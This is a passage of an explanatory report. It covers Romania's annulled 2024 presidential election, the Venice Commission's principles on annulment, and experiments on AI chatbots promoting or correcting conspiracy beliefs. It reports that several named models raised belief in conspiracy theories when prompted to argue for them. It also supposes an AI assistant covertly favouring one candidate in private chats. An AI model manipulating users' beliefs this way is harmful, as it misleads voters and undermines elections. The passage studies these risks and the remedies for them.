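Nobody knows whether the campaign changed the result. Georgescu would have missed the run-off if about a sixth of his voters had stayed at home, going by the figures in *2 ani de la anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024* (2026), a chronology on the news site Ziare.com. Only 2,740 votes separated second place from third, so a tiny influence could have changed who faced him in the run-off. Septimius Pârvu of the Romanian think tank Expert Forum told Swissinfo that many people had really been voting against the governing parties. One poll showing 1% support is also a poor baseline, because most polls that year were wrong about the result.

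### Why a court can't simply recount

The Venice Commission contrasts Romania's annulment with earlier ones over problems with the voting itself. Austria's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential run-off in 2016 because officials had passed on early results and mishandled postal votes. Ukraine's Supreme Court did the same in 2004 because of widespread fraud. A judge can often estimate how many votes such problems affected. After a covert campaign, every ballot may be valid, and the judge has to guess how people would have voted without the campaign.

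For this reason, the commission thinks a court shouldn't need proof that the irregularities changed the result, but the irregularities should raise "genuine and objective doubts" about it. The commission also says a court must not rely solely on classified intelligence, because outsiders couldn't check the court's reasoning. It did not rule on the Romanian decision, but Romania Insider's *Venice Commission concludes Romania's annulment of presidential elections was problematic* concluded that the Romanian court had breached most of the commission's principles.

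The commission doubted that the content of a candidate's messages could justify an annulment, since candidates have a right to free expression. Rules on campaign money and transparency give a court firmer grounds, and the Romanian court relied on them. But if an AI assistant quietly favoured one candidate in private conversations, and nobody paid for the bias or ran an advertisement, that might not break any election law. A court might then have no grounds to annul the vote, even after somebody discovered the bias.

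### The price of the rerun

Romania held the new election in May 2025, so voters waited five more months to choose a president. It also barred Georgescu, who had received the most votes the first time, from running. The Venice Commission points out that a rerun never really repeats the original election, because circumstances will have changed.

Pârvu called the annulment a "nuclear decision" that may do lasting damage to Romanian democracy. Romanians already had little trust in politicians and parties, and he thinks the distrust has now spread to elections. If he is right, annulling the vote to protect it from manipulation has done some of the damage a manipulator might have wanted.

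The dispute continued in late 2026. According to Elbers (2026), in *2024*, Dan said Russian influence was not why the court had annulled the election, then clarified within hours that Moscow had still tried to manipulate it. On 3 December he said Georgescu had links to Russia and had benefited from a Russian disinformation campaign, but gave no details, according to 24tv.ua's *Російський слід у виборах Румунії*. By then he had changed or abandoned his deadline for an official report at least six times, according to the Ziare.com chronology.

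Courts haven't settled the matter either. The European Court of Human Rights declared Georgescu's complaint inadmissible, which doesn't mean it found the annulment justified. La Verità's *Romania, si sgretolano le accuse dietro l’annullamento delle elezioni* reports that in a separate criminal case against him, a Bucharest appeal court ruled that prosecutors had obtained much of their evidence illegally. The article is openly hostile to the annulment. The ruling concerns how prosecutors collected the evidence, so it doesn't show that the online campaign was genuine.

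Romania's response to covert influence is still one of the fastest in this report. Its court cancelled the election before the winner could take office, and in some countries nobody can cancel an election after that point. The court moved this quickly by ruling before anyone had tested the evidence in public, which is a large part of why so many Romanians reject the decision.

### Correcting false beliefs

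A correction can fail even when people remember it. In a 1994 experiment, the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. One report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many readers still used the paint and gas to explain the fire. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. A correction works better if it supplies another explanation, such as arson, because otherwise people tend to fill the gap in the story with what they heard first.

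AI may be good at filling such gaps, because it can respond to whatever a particular person finds convincing. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments that tested this ability with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, talked to an AI that argued either for or against it, and then rated their belief again.

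| AI | Change when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

These experiments had no control group, but in earlier ones of the same kind, belief barely changed among people who discussed an unrelated topic. A fifth model, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them, so belief fell by 14 points among people it was supposed to convince. The difference shows that developers can build in resistance to this kind of misuse, and that several leading ones had not.

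The researchers then told the people that the AI had misled them, and had a second AI rebut the first AI's false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered their belief by 19.2 points, leaving them almost 6 points more sceptical than when they started. False beliefs that come from an AI can apparently be corrected, at least in the first few minutes.

These were nearly ideal conditions for a correction. The researchers knew exactly who had heard which false claims, and the participants were still at their computers and had not yet acted on their new beliefs, for example by falling out with a relative. After a real campaign, usually only the company running the chatbot could find the people who need correcting, and it would have to admit to them that its product had misled them.

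People the AI had misled were less likely to suspect that they needed correcting. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments as slightly stronger than the other group did (4.1 against 3.8 out of 5) and said it gave them more new information. Their trust in AI also rose slightly more, and they thought it just as unbiased. (One sentence in the paper gives the opposite result for the four experiments combined, but it conflicts with the abstract and may be an error.) These results illustrate the argument about misled voters and auditors on a small scale, since the group with more reason to complain about the AI was more pleased with it.

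Fact-checking wouldn't catch everything either. When GPT-4o had to use accurate claims, it still raised belief by 4.6 points because it chose suggestive facts and left out their context.

The results on sharing are more encouraging. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. After the AI argued against the theory, the share of participants who would probably post in favour of it fell by 24 percentage points. When the AI argued for the theory, no model produced a clear increase. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe, which would slow the spread of a false belief. But participants never published their posts, and a false belief can affect how someone votes even if they never share it.

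### Corrections while the news is breaking

A correction is most useful soon after an event, when the facts are least clear. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested corrections in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. All 1,514 participants already held conspiratorial views about one of the events. Some talked to an AI that tried to change their minds, some read a list of known facts, and others talked to an AI about something else.

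The AI lowered belief in people's own theories by about 7 points compared with the unrelated conversation, and about 6 compared with the list of facts. After the attack on Trump, when people knew almost nothing about the gunman, the AI relied less on evidence and more on urging people to wait for evidence. So AI can help before investigators have established what happened. But average belief was above 60 in both experiments, so a 7-point drop leaves most of that belief intact.

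The lasting benefits were inconsistent. Two months later, police found another gunman on Trump's property. People who had talked to the AI about the first attack had about half the odds of believing that the truth about the second would stay hidden. The conversation about Kirk had no detectable effect on beliefs about a church attack a few weeks later, although participants scored about 3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs.

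### Delay can be irreversible too

People who want to move quickly can reply that waiting also causes losses nobody can undo. The OECD makes this point about policy in general, since money spent on equipment that serves only one purpose may be impossible to recover. If a hospital waits a year for evidence about a good AI adviser, it can't go back and treat the patients the adviser would have helped that year.

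The invented example already includes some loss from delay, because waiting cuts the gain from a sound adviser from 10 to 8. If the council would learn the truth by waiting, adopting now would be the better choice only if delay cut the gain from 10 to below 2.5, a loss of more than three-quarters. But if the council would learn nothing, it would get nothing in return for any loss from delay. The reply is therefore strongest in the cases that worry people most, where an influence is so well hidden that another year of watching wouldn't reveal it.

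Trying to stop an influence can also cause harm that can't be repaired, and so can waiting for better evidence. If Romania's court had waited, the run-off would have gone ahead two days later, and Georgescu might have become president. Instead, the court acted at once and threw out more than nine million votes on evidence that people still dispute.

Restrictions on AI persuasion can have a similar drawback. A rule that stopped chatbots from changing anybody's political beliefs would also stop them from talking people out of conspiracy theories, which few other methods do well. Costello and Pelrine's team found a less damaging remedy for at least part of the problem. When they told GPT-4o to use only accurate claims, it lost about two-thirds of its power to promote conspiracy theories but hardly any of its power to correct them. A developer could also withdraw that instruction the same day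 if it turned out to do harm.
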